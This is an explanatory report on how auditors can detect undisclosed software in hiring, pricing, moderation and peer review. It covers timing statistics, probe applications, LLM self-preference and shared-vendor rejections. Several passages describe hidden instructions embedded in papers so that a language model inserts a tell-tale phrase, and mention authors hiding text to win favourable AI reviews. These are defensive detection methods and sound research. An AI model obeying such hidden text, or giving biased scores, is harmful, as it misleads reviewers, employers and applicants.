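Workday could make that comparison, whereas Mobley had only his emails. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also retrieve the rating that a feature called Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant, on a scale from "strong" to "low".

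### The inference in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how strongly a fast night-time rejection might suggest automation. Suppose an auditor starts with a 30 per cent probability that a decision was automated, and that 20 per cent of automated decisions produce a rejection at night within an hour of the application, compared with 1 per cent of human decisions. The 20 per cent figure is well below 100 per cent because most people apply during the day and some employers delay their emails.

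Out of 1,000 such decisions, software makes 300 and people make 700. Fast night-time rejections account for 60 of the automated decisions and seven of the human ones, so the probability that such a rejection was automated is about 90 per cent (60 out of 67). This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 20.

If overseas staff and late-working recruiters raise the human rate to 5 per cent, human decisions produce 35 fast night-time rejections instead of seven. The probability that such a rejection was automated then falls to 60 out of 95, or about 63 per cent. It is lower still if the human rate stays at 1 per cent but most employers that use software delay its emails.

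| Fast night-time rejections when software decides | When a person decides | Likelihood ratio | Probability of automation, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 63% |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 46% |

An auditor learns very little when no fast night-time rejection arrives. In the first row's figures, 80 per cent of automated decisions and 99 per cent of human ones do not produce such a rejection, so its absence lowers the probability of automation only from 30 to 26 per cent.

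The result depends heavily on how often people send fast night-time rejections, which is hard to measure. An auditor could send applications to small employers where people are known to read every application, and count the fast night-time rejections. But if two in a hundred applications were rejected this way, the true rate could plausibly be 1 or 5 per cent, and small employers may not resemble large ones.

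The total number of rejections the applicant received also matters. If people made all of the decisions on a hundred applications, and 1 per cent of human decisions lead to a fast night-time rejection, the applicant should expect one such email. If 30 per cent of the decisions were automated, the expected number is about seven. One such email out of a hundred is therefore no reason to think that any of the employers used software, and an auditor who sees only one should doubt the 30 per cent starting figure. So the auditor should report the timing of every reply, including the unremarkable ones.

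Ten rejections at 1:50 a.m. from the same employer are not independent evidence, because its mail system may send everything at that time.

### Minutes and seconds

The exact minute and second of a post can be more informative than the hour. In *Detecting and Analyzing Automated Activity on Twitter* (2011), Zhang and Paxson tested accounts for automation using only the public timestamps of their posts. People rarely care about the exact minute or second when they post, so a person's posts should fall about evenly across the minutes of the hour and the seconds of the minute. A program that runs on an hourly timer will post at nearly the same minute every time.

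Zhang and Paxson used Pearson's chi-square test to measure how unevenly posts were spread across the hour. The analyst divides the hour into equal slots and calculates how many posts each slot would hold if the posts were spread evenly. For each slot, the analyst subtracts this expected number from the actual number, squares the difference and divides by the expected number. The sum over all the slots is the test statistic.

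With 120 posts and twelve five-minute slots, the expected count is ten posts per slot. For someone who posts without regard to the minute, the statistic will usually be near 11 and will exceed 31 only about one time in a thousand. If a scheduler sends all 120 posts on the hour, one slot holds 120 and the others hold none, so the statistic is 1,320. The test can also detect partial automation. If the scheduler sends only 24 of the posts and the other 96 are evenly spread, the first slot holds 32 and the rest hold eight each. The statistic is then about 53, still far above 31.

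A scheduler can also make posting times too regular. A program that posts every five minutes puts exactly ten posts in each slot, so the statistic is zero. A person's posts would almost never be spread that evenly, and Zhang and Paxson also treated excessive evenness as a sign of automation.

Zhang and Paxson found that 16 per cent of active accounts showed a high degree of automation. Each post also carried a label naming the program that sent it, which offered a partial check. But the labels could not reliably show which accounts were automated, because some accounts faked them. They concluded that 11 per cent of the accounts that appeared to post only through a web browser were automated.

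Testing whether replies are spread evenly across the minutes of the hour can detect automated sending, but an auditor of employers or landlords wants to detect automated decisions. A recruiter who rejects people by hand will fail the test if the mail system sends messages on the hour, while software that makes the decisions itself will pass if it waits a random time before replying. The test also needs a lot of data. A common rule of thumb requires at least five expected observations in each slot, which means 60 replies for twelve five-minute slots and 300 for one-minute slots. One employer will seldom send an auditor that many. Combining replies from different employers doesn't help, because each may send its mail at a different minute, and the combined times can look as evenly spread as a person's.

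### Checking what a platform declares

Sometimes an organisation declares whether it used software, and an outsider can compare the declaration with the timing of its response. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms must file a record in a public database each time they moderate something in the EU, such as by removing a post or suspending an account. The platform reports whether it used automation to detect the content and to decide what to do about it. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these records, which eight social media platforms filed for March to October 2024.

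X, formerly Twitter, filed about 628,000 moderation records and reported a delay of exactly zero between publication and moderation. In the last hundred days of the period, it declared purely manual moderation in 99 per cent of its records. On almost all platforms, more automation goes with shorter delays, so Tessa and colleagues considered this combination implausible, especially as X's records mainly concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people would struggle to find by hand on that scale.

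X's records had not improved since the database opened in September 2023. Tessa and colleagues compared the database's first hundred days with the last hundred days of their study period and found no significant difference in how much automation X declared or what it moderated (p = 0.99). Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, had already examined all 353 million records from the first hundred days and found more inconsistencies in X's records than in any other platform's.

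Bad record-keeping may explain X's figures better than the possibility that X automated its moderation and declared otherwise. Tessa and colleagues measured delay in days. If the count goes by calendar date, a post published at 11:50 p.m. and removed at 12:10 a.m. has a delay of one day. If X's moderators removed each post an hour after publication, and posts were spread evenly around the clock, about one removal in 24, or roughly 26,000 of the 628,000, would fall on the following date. Software that took one minute would still leave more than 400. A delay of zero days for every post therefore doesn't fit either human or automated moderation very well, but it would appear if X's system copied the date of the action into the field for the date of publication.

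The figure of "exactly zero" may be rounded, however, because Tessa and colleagues also list three dates on which X's delays changed abruptly, which could not happen in a constant series.

Other platforms also filed records that cannot be right. On 10 May 2024 TikTok filed more than 12,000 records of content being moderated before it was published, though these made up only about 0.1 per cent of its records for that day. Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn made the same kind of error. Such errors will be overrepresented in an audit that looks only at the fastest decisions, so it is worth removing impossible records before drawing conclusions from speed.

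Even accurate records can be ambiguous. Facebook repeatedly took some actions about a month after publication, and Tessa and colleagues could not tell whether people were reviewing content in batches or software was running on a schedule. On 30 September 2024, YouTube removed an unusually large number of fraudulent advertisements. It declared that software had helped find them but that people had made every decision. That may be accurate, but a reviewer who approves whatever the software finds would also count as a manual decision-maker, much like the doctors who signed Cigna's refusals in batches.

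### Prices that follow a target

Sellers change their prices far more often than employers reply to one applicant, so an auditor can collect a long series of prices from a single seller. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson collected about four months of prices for 1,641 best-selling products. They visited each product's page every 25 minutes and recorded every competing seller's price.

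They reasoned that simple repricing software follows a target, such as the lowest price for the product, the second-lowest, or Amazon's own. For each seller and product, they measured how closely the seller's price moved with each target. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the rank order of the two price series and so can detect a seller who always stays a dollar below the target or 5 per cent above it. They flagged the 543 sellers who had changed a product's price at least 20 times and whose price had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.7 with a target.

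Chen and colleagues knew which sellers behaved as repricing software would, but had no list of the sellers who used it. A diligent person could change a price 20 times over several months and match the lowest competitor each time. Two prices can also move together because both respond to something else, such as falling costs or the approach of Christmas. The significance test gives less protection than it appears to, because prices that drift slowly often correlate by chance. A study that tests thousands of sellers also has to consider its false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged sellers that were flagged wrongly.

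This method is also likely to miss some automated sellers. It would not detect a program that sets prices from the seller's stock levels or past sales, because such a program follows no visible target. Observations 25 minutes apart also cannot distinguish a seller who reacts to a rival in ten seconds from one who takes 15 minutes, although the first is almost certainly a program and the second could be a person.

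### Finding the date when software arrived

German petrol stations must report price changes to the federal competition authority as they happen, so researchers can see how quickly one station responds to another. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They knew that pricing software had become widely available in Germany in 2017 but not which stations had bought it, so they looked for structural breaks, which are dates when the statistical pattern of a series changes abruptly.

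For each possible date, the analyst fits one average to the data before it and another to the data after it, then measures how much better the two averages fit than a single average for the whole period. The date with the largest improvement is the best candidate for a break. Because the analyst has picked the best of hundreds of dates, the improvement must be larger to count as evidence than it would for a date chosen in advance. An auditor who knows from a press release when an organisation bought its software can test that date alone, so a smaller improvement is enough.

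A single break in a station's pricing pattern could have many causes, such as a new manager or a new competitor nearby. Assad and colleagues therefore tested several markers of automated pricing. The 2021 draft used three: how many times a day a station changed its price, the average size of the changes, and how quickly the station responded to a rival's change. It classified a station as having adopted the software if at least two markers showed breaks within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this definition. The published version used four markers and classified about 20 per cent as adopters, a difference of about 1,500 stations in a country with roughly 15,000.

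A hypothetical calculation shows why such definitions matter. Suppose no station has adopted automation, but each marker has one unrelated break in a random week of a 150-week period. The chance that at least two of three breaks fall within four weeks of each other is about 15 per cent. With four markers the chance rises to about 28 per cent, because six pairs could coincide instead of three. If the analyst requires three of the four breaks to fall within the same four weeks, the chance drops below 1 per cent. Adding a marker can therefore increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how many markers have to agree. Real stations will often have no significant break at all, so chance agreement should be less common among them.

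Assad and colleagues had no direct record of which stations used the software either. Their best supporting evidence is that the breaks were concentrated around the middle of 2017, when the software was spreading. Random coincidences would not cluster like that. The clustering makes it likely that many flagged stations had adopted software, but it does not show which ones. A station that still set prices by hand might also show a break in 2017 if a neighbour adopted software and began changing prices ten times a day, because the manager would have to change prices more often to keep up.

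The study's main finding was that profit margins rose at stations classified as adopters if they had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. Classification errors matter less for an average like this than for a claim about one station. If the errors are unrelated to margins, they tend to make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one. A regulator would need much better evidence to accuse a particular station of using the software.

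Anyone who has sent applications to employers for long enough could use the same test on them. An employer whose rejections took four days on average until March and forty minutes afterwards has probably changed something. It may only have changed the system that sends its emails, so the auditor should look for a second measure that changes abruptly at about the same time, such as the share of applicants who advance or the wording of the letters.

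### Studies that know who uses the software

More recent research on pricing shows that the timing of automated price changes varies widely. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers changed prices at any hour of the day, another about once a day, and others about once a week. A retailer that updates thousands of prices together every week is clearly using software, but a test based on speed or frequency would probably classify it as human. The weekly schedule also doesn't show whether a program or a person chose the new prices.

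Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) used data from a company that supplies repricing software to Amazon sellers, which is much closer to ground truth than the data Chen and colleagues had. Some sellers used the software to undercut their rivals. Others periodically raised their prices to encourage rivals to do the same. Because these increases repeatedly move a seller away from the lowest price, the correlation between the seller's price and the lowest price may fall below 0.7 even though a program sets every price.

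In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim collected evidence by hand on which American property managers had adopted rent-setting software, then compared the rents of adopters and non-adopters from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more when the market was strong and cut them more when it was weak. Because Calder-Wang and Kim identified the adopters before looking at rents, instead of inferring software use from pricing patterns as Chen and colleagues had, this pattern can be treated as a finding about the software.

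An auditor of hiring or lending could do something similar on a smaller scale. Vendors often name their customers in press releases and case studies, so the auditor can measure the reply times of known users. These measurements would replace the hypothetical 20 per cent in the Bayes calculation with a real figure. The figure for human decisions is harder to replace, because organisations rarely announce that they do not use software.

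## Test inputs that software and people treat differently

An auditor can pick a feature that should affect only software, or only people, and add it to a randomly chosen half of the test applications. This kind of probe is meant to influence the decision itself, whereas reply times may reflect only how the employer's mail system works, because an employer can delay its emails.

Suppose 30 per cent of the applications with the feature succeed, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. In a large enough sample, that difference suggests software is involved only if recruiters ignore the feature. If recruiters would also favour it by ten percentage points, the difference is not evidence of automation. So the auditor should first measure how people react, perhaps by asking recruiters to rate invented CVs with and without the feature, as Kessler and colleagues did with grades and work experience.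 Finding no difference is only weak evidence that people made the decisions, because the software may ignore the feature too, and any difference shrinks when only some of the tested organisations use software.

### Sending the same application twice

The simplest test is to submit the same application twice. A fixed program gives both copies the same result, whereas a person's judgement varies with tiredness, mood and the previous CV. If each copy succeeds independently with probability p, the two results match with probability p² + (1−p)², the chance that both succeed plus the chance that both fail. With a fixed program, they match 100 per cent of the time.

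| Success rate (p) | Chance that one pair agrees | Chance that ten pairs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 2% |
| 10% | 82% | 14% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 37% |

Bertrand and Mullainathan found callback rates below 10 per cent. At such rates, most pairs of applications get the same result because neither gets a reply. The test works best with applications that succeed about half the time, and an auditor may need to send trial applications to find them.

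Treating a recruiter's decisions as independent also makes people look more erratic than they are, since a recruiter who reads the same CV twice will usually see the same strengths in it. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study by Fogelholm and colleagues in which two panels judged the same 65 medical grant proposals, with a kappa of 0.23. If recruiters were no more consistent than that, pairs with a 50 per cent success rate would agree about 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. A single recruiter is probably more consistent than two panels, which would make a person harder to tell from a program.

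The bigger problem is that much screening software no longer gives fixed results. For *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), two staff members of the campaign group Privacy International applied for jobs that the group had posted on trial accounts with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Each staff member applied once to every advertisement for one of the jobs, using the same CV each time, and then ten times to a single advertisement. The group also controlled the employer's account, so it could see the scores, which an outside auditor cannot.

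Talenteria scored the same legal officer CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the ten copies went to one advertisement. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a match of 28 per cent and the other two different scores. In Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, the staff gave the same scripted answers in each session, but the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

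The group then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications fell below that mark. Ten applications make 45 pairs, and in 16 of them (36 per cent) one application should have passed and the other failed. An auditor seeing that much disagreement might well have concluded that a person was deciding. The technologist applications all scored below 6, so every pair should have agreed, but the platform put two with scores of 2.83 in the reject folder and left others with the same score out of it. Privacy International thought this might be a technical fault.

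Different results for identical applications are therefore no longer good evidence that a person made the decisions. How often software produces them depends on its design and on how close the application is to the pass mark. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, compared two ways of scoring research papers out of 100 with the same language model. Repeated scores for a paper had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with a carefully engineered system and 2.8 points with a one-paragraph prompt. If CV scores varied by the same amounts and the pass mark was 70, two copies of a CV that averages 71 would get the same result about 86 per cent of the time with the engineered system and 54 per cent with the prompt, assuming normally distributed scores. Two copies of a CV that averages 80 would almost always get the same result with either. Even the most consistent AI reviewers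 in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave a paper a different rating on a second review in 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

In its reply to Privacy International, Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that its scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It had since replaced models of OpenAI's GPT-4 generation with the GPT-5 family, and said it releases a new version of its product about once a month. Different versions of the software may therefore score two copies of a CV sent several weeks apart. Sending the copies close together avoids this but makes it easier for the employer to spot the duplicates.

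A better version of the test changes something that a person would not notice. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict a candidate's personality. The predictions changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the CV's file format. An auditor could randomly send half of the applications as PDFs and half as Word documents that look the same on screen. Random variation in the scores would average out over many applications, but a preference for one format would remain. A recruiter looking at the page would have no reason to prefer either format.

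### Text that only software reads

Academic conferences have used a more powerful version of this idea on the researchers who review submitted papers. Many conferences forbid reviewers to have a language model write their reviews. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed that the organisers add an instruction to the paper's file that a language model will process but a person looking at the page will not see. The instruction asks for a particular phrase in the review, so a reviewer who gives the file to a chatbot and submits its answer will probably submit the phrase too.

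The organisers draw the phrase at random from a long list, separately for each paper, and someone who writes a review unaided does not know which phrase was drawn. If the phrase has to appear at a fixed place, such as the opening, the chance that an innocent reviewer matches it is therefore at most one divided by the length of the list, whatever their writing style. One of Rao and colleagues' lists had 1,200 possible openings, and another had 109,989 invented citations. A detector that looks for typical machine phrasing has no such limit on false accusations, and will keep flagging the same innocent person if they happen to write that way.

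Even a small risk of a false accusation in each review adds up over thousands of reviews. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of reviews. If the organisers use the list of 1,200 openings and accept a 5 per cent risk of making any false accusation, the correction stops them from flagging anyone once there are more than 60 reviews, because a single match always has at least a 1 in 1,200 probability of occurring by chance.

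Rao and colleagues get round this by having the organisers count how many reviews open with any phrase on the list before checking which phrase each paper carried. Each of those openings has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching its own paper's phrase by luck. If there are no more than 60, the chance of even one false accusation is at most 60 in 1,200, or 5 per cent, however many reviews the conference received. If there are more, the organisers set aside the reviews or phrases that cause the most matches until the total is low enough. The method made no false accusations in a test on more than ten thousand reviews. In the most successful set-up, language models included the requested citation 98.6 per cent of the time.

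The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) applied the method in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They took action only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all. The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers, and a person confirmed each flagged review. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

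That figure doesn't measure how many offenders the check missed. The organisers thought it might catch only the most careless, partly because news of it was public for almost the whole review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model in an anonymous survey after the conference. If that share held for everyone under the ban, the 506 flagged reviewers would account for every offender only if the ban covered about 2,250 of the conference's more than 17,000 reviewers. Some of those who admitted it may have used a model only to polish their own sentences, which would not trigger the check.

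The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also put hidden instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a reviewer could easily write without seeing the instruction. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, the organisers could not rely on the protection of drawing them at random. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover converted a paper into a Word document, saw the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it.

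Auer's mistake would be a serious problem in a hiring audit. Recruitment systems often show recruiters the text extracted from a CV, and a recruiter who notices a hidden instruction may reject the applicant for dishonesty. The auditor would mistake a person's reaction for a program's. Some researchers have hidden messages in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI, so vendors have good reason to look for the same trick in CVs. If the software rejects any file that contains hidden text, the auditor may detect that filter but learn nothing about how the software treats ordinary applicants.

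Conferences also have the advantage of receiving a written review, which can contain the phrase. Most employers send only a standard letter or nothing. An auditor could get a marker back from a chatbot, such as one that handles leasing, or from an employer that sends individual feedback. Otherwise the auditor would have to use the hidden text to request a better score, which would manipulate the decision being studied.

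Scores alone can sometimes show that a machine made a judgement. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell human judgements from those of language models without written comments, using groups of four judgements from the same source. When each judgement contained several scores, as conference reviews do, a standard classifier rated a machine's group as more machine-like than a person's 99 per cent of the time. On a set of document rankings with only one score per judgement, the figure was 57 per cent, barely better than guessing, and an employer's yes or no contains even less information than a score.

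Li and colleagues designed their detector to also use the text being judged, including its length and readability, because language models tend to reward such surface qualities. Auditors write the applications, so they can vary these qualities deliberately.

### Who wrote the application

An auditor could also randomise which language model, if any, writes each cover letter. If a screening model rates its own writing higher, the test might reveal both that a model is screening applications and which model it is.

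*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence for such a preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked it to models' ability to recognise their own text. In hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang found that models chose CVs they had written over human-written equivalents 67 to 82 per cent of the time. But they also found that some evaluators showed no consistent preference when comparing one model's CVs with another's.

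Pagan and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above an evaluator's average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, as most employers would, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. For comparison, the average standard deviation of an evaluator's repeated scores for the same documents was as high as half a point.

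Some models favoured their own letters by more than this, but much of that preference was common to all the evaluators:

| Model (letter and CV together) | Average advantage of its letters across all nine evaluators | Advantage it gave its own letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.12 | +0.14 |

Only the gap between the two columns helps identify the screening model, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash that gap is 0.02 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favour letters it had written at all. DeepSeek V3.2 strongly favoured letters by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so if those letters did best in an audit, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the employer was using an OpenAI model.

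The auditor also sees only whether an application passed. Suppose a quarter of applicants score within any one-point band around the pass mark. An advantage of 0.22 points would then change the result for about 5.5% of applicants, and an advantage of 0.02 points for about 0.5%. Employers can also change the model or the instructions they give it. Talenteria lets some customers choose among OpenAI's models, so an auditor who knew the vendor would still not know which model was screening applications.

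Pagan and colleagues knew which model was scoring each letter, and by their account the earlier experiments also measured the preferences of known models. None of these studies shows that an outsider can identify an employer's screening model from its decisions. With preferences this small, an audit of ordinary size is unlikely to identify the model.

Auditors can more realistically use authorship to detect that some language model is screening, because the preference for AI-written over human-written text is much larger. But they still need to know what recruiters think of the same letters, and Pagan and colleagues had no human readers. Recruiters might like the same features as the evaluators, which mostly rewarded letters for closely matching the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, for being easier to read. Once Pagan and colleagues accounted for measurable features like these,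 knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more.

An auditor can distinguish software from human reviewers more clearly by submitting an application that matches the advertisement's wording but contains an error any attentive person would notice. Privacy International created such applications almost by accident when its staff gave ChatGPT the job advertisement and a list of their previous jobs, then submitted the CVs it wrote without correcting them. The technologist's CV still had "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of a qualification. Manatal still gave it matches of 55 and 78 per cent in identical submissions, compared with 28 per cent for most copies of the technologist's own CV. Manatal and Talenteria also both preferred the legal officer's ChatGPT CV, which had similar gaps. Talenteria said that it does not deliberately favour AI-written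 CVs, but that a CV tailored to a job description may contain more matching terms.

Webster found related weaknesses with mismatched CVs and added keywords. Several of the eight AI platforms tested failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. But such faults do not last. A newer model may detect an unfilled placeholder, and a recruiter who skims a hundred CVs for keywords may miss it, so the auditor has to check how both the software and recruiters handle the input shortly before the test.

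### When a person signs the decision

Most employers that use screening software keep a person involved. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested how much difference the person makes by giving 528 participants up to four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three candidates to interview. The CVs were of similar quality, with names and club memberships that indicated race. Some tasks came with recommendations that were supposedly from an AI system but that the researchers had set to be neutral or to favour one racial group.

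Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. This happened whether the recommendations followed common stereotypes or went against them. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant. The choices were hypothetical, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired may take more care.

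A probe can therefore detect software even if a person made the final choice. Suppose a recruiter selects 90 per cent of the candidates whom the software recommends and 10 per cent of the others. If a feature that the recruiter ignores raises the share of applications recommended by 20 percentage points, it will raise the share selected by 16 points (20 × 0.8). This is close to the 20 points that the auditor would see if the software decided alone. The auditor could not tell from the size of the effect whether a recruiter was usually following the software's recommendations or slightly less sensitive software was deciding alone.

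A positive result may come from software that reads the file but does not judge it. If a parser scrambles Word documents and leaves the employment history blank, a recruiter who sees only the extracted record will reject more of those applicants. The file format then affects the outcome even though the recruiter makes every decision. Agarwal and colleagues noted a similar limit to the ICML findings, which showed only that a reviewer had used a language model at some point in writing the review. The reviewer might still have read the paper and chosen the rating.

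Employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that they mostly use automated tools early in recruitment, before any direct human contact. According to the ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?*, these uses include scoring and ranking CVs, but employers do not apply the tools to every candidate. Privacy International quotes the ICO's view that the extent and quality of human review partly determine whether a system makes decisions or only supports them. A single probe does not measure the extent or quality of that review.

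The auditor can randomise a feature that should affect only software, such as the file format, and separately randomise a fault that should affect only an attentive person, such as an unfilled placeholder that the software is known to miss. This produces four versions of the application, and the pattern of results across them gives some idea of how the employer decides.

| What changes the outcome | Most likely explanation |
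|---|---|
| Only the feature aimed at software | Software decides, or a person approves its output without reading the application |
| Only the feature aimed at people | A person decides, with little influence from software |
| Both | Software affects the result, and a person also reads at least some applications |
| Neither | The features are too weak, or the applications are too far from the pass mark |

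If both features matter, the employer may be using software to reject some applicants and people to choose among the rest, or the same recruiter may be considering both a score and the CV. An auditor who can see an early result, such as an invitation to an online assessment, can check whether the placeholder affects it. If the placeholder makes no difference there but does at the interview stage, people probably began reading only after the software had rejected some applicants.

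## Correlated rejections across employers that share a vendor

If many employers screen applicants with the same vendor's model, they will tend to reject the same people. An auditor might therefore detect hidden software by comparing outcomes across employers, without working out how any one of them decides. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same or similar software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents an early formal model in which each firm either ranks candidates itself or uses a single vendor's ranking, and every firm that uses the vendor gets the same list.

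*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. He could not have learned this from the rejections alone, because unconnected employers may also all reject a weak applicant.

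### One vendor's records

The best evidence that the pattern occurs comes from pymetrics, a vendor that gave researchers four years of its records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, it does not recommend about 42 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average and employers are unlikely to consider them further.

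The vendor stores game results and reuses them for 330 days, so two employers often judge a person on the same performance. Some employers also shared a model, as 42 models served more than one company. But very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the correlation must come from different models that weigh the same game results in similar ways.

The software rejected every application from 10 per cent of the people who applied to four positions and from 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. The 4 per cent is only about 21 people, because 84 per cent of applicants applied only once and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. These figures count positions, and some of a person's applications may have gone to the same employer.

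To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated an independence baseline, the share of people who would be rejected everywhere they applied if the decisions were unconnected. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person applied to. Someone who applied to three positions that reject 30, 40 and 50 per cent of applicants would have a 6 per cent chance of being rejected from all three (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). The baseline is the average of these chances over everyone who made the same number of applications. It is equivalent to how often every applicant would be rejected if a different, randomly chosen person applied to each position.

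The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain (χ² = 18,481, p < 0.001). Bommasani and colleagues show the baseline only as a graph, but the gap can be roughly estimated. If every position rejected half its applicants (somewhat more than the average) and the decisions were independent, 6 per cent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 0.1 per cent of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. That is less than one of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, compared with the 21 observed.

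Some of these people may just have applied for unsuitable jobs. To check, the researchers asked pymetrics to run its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants as if each had applied everywhere. This was possible because the models always give the same game results the same score. The test produced outcomes for 939 people on 495 models, and everyone passed at least 52.

Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also tried a narrower version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one real applicant with the models that had already assessed that person. This left an average of about 145 models per person, from which they drew at random. It took 25 applications for the share of people rejected by every model to fall below 0.1 per cent, whereas it would have taken 10 if the decisions were independent. So a shared vendor makes outcomes more alike, but an auditor should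 not expect all of the vendor's customers to reject the same people.

### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

Under American guidelines, a hiring process is suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Across all the pymetrics data, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor's own researchers had also pooled the data and found no cause for concern.

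When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell below the four-fifths mark for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants. These figures count only gaps that were statistically significant after a correction that holds the false discovery rate to 5 per cent. The affected positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) misreports these as shares of applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7 per cent applied to at least one affected position. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

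Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it passes 60 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of White applicants for the finance job. If each group's applicants are split equally between the two jobs, the overall pass rate is 45 per cent for both groups, even though the results for each job fail the four-fifths test. An outside auditor who pooled results from all of a vendor's customers could miss such gaps.

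### Unequal applicants

Employers that share no software will still reject many of the same people if some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose each employer rejects 20 per cent of the stronger half of applicants and 80 per cent of the weaker half. Two employers deciding independently will both reject 4 per cent of the stronger half and 64 per cent of the weaker half, or 34 per cent of all applicants. But each employer rejects 50 per cent of applicants overall, so the independence baseline predicts that both will reject only 25 per cent. An auditor could easily mistake the extra nine percentage points for evidence of shared software.

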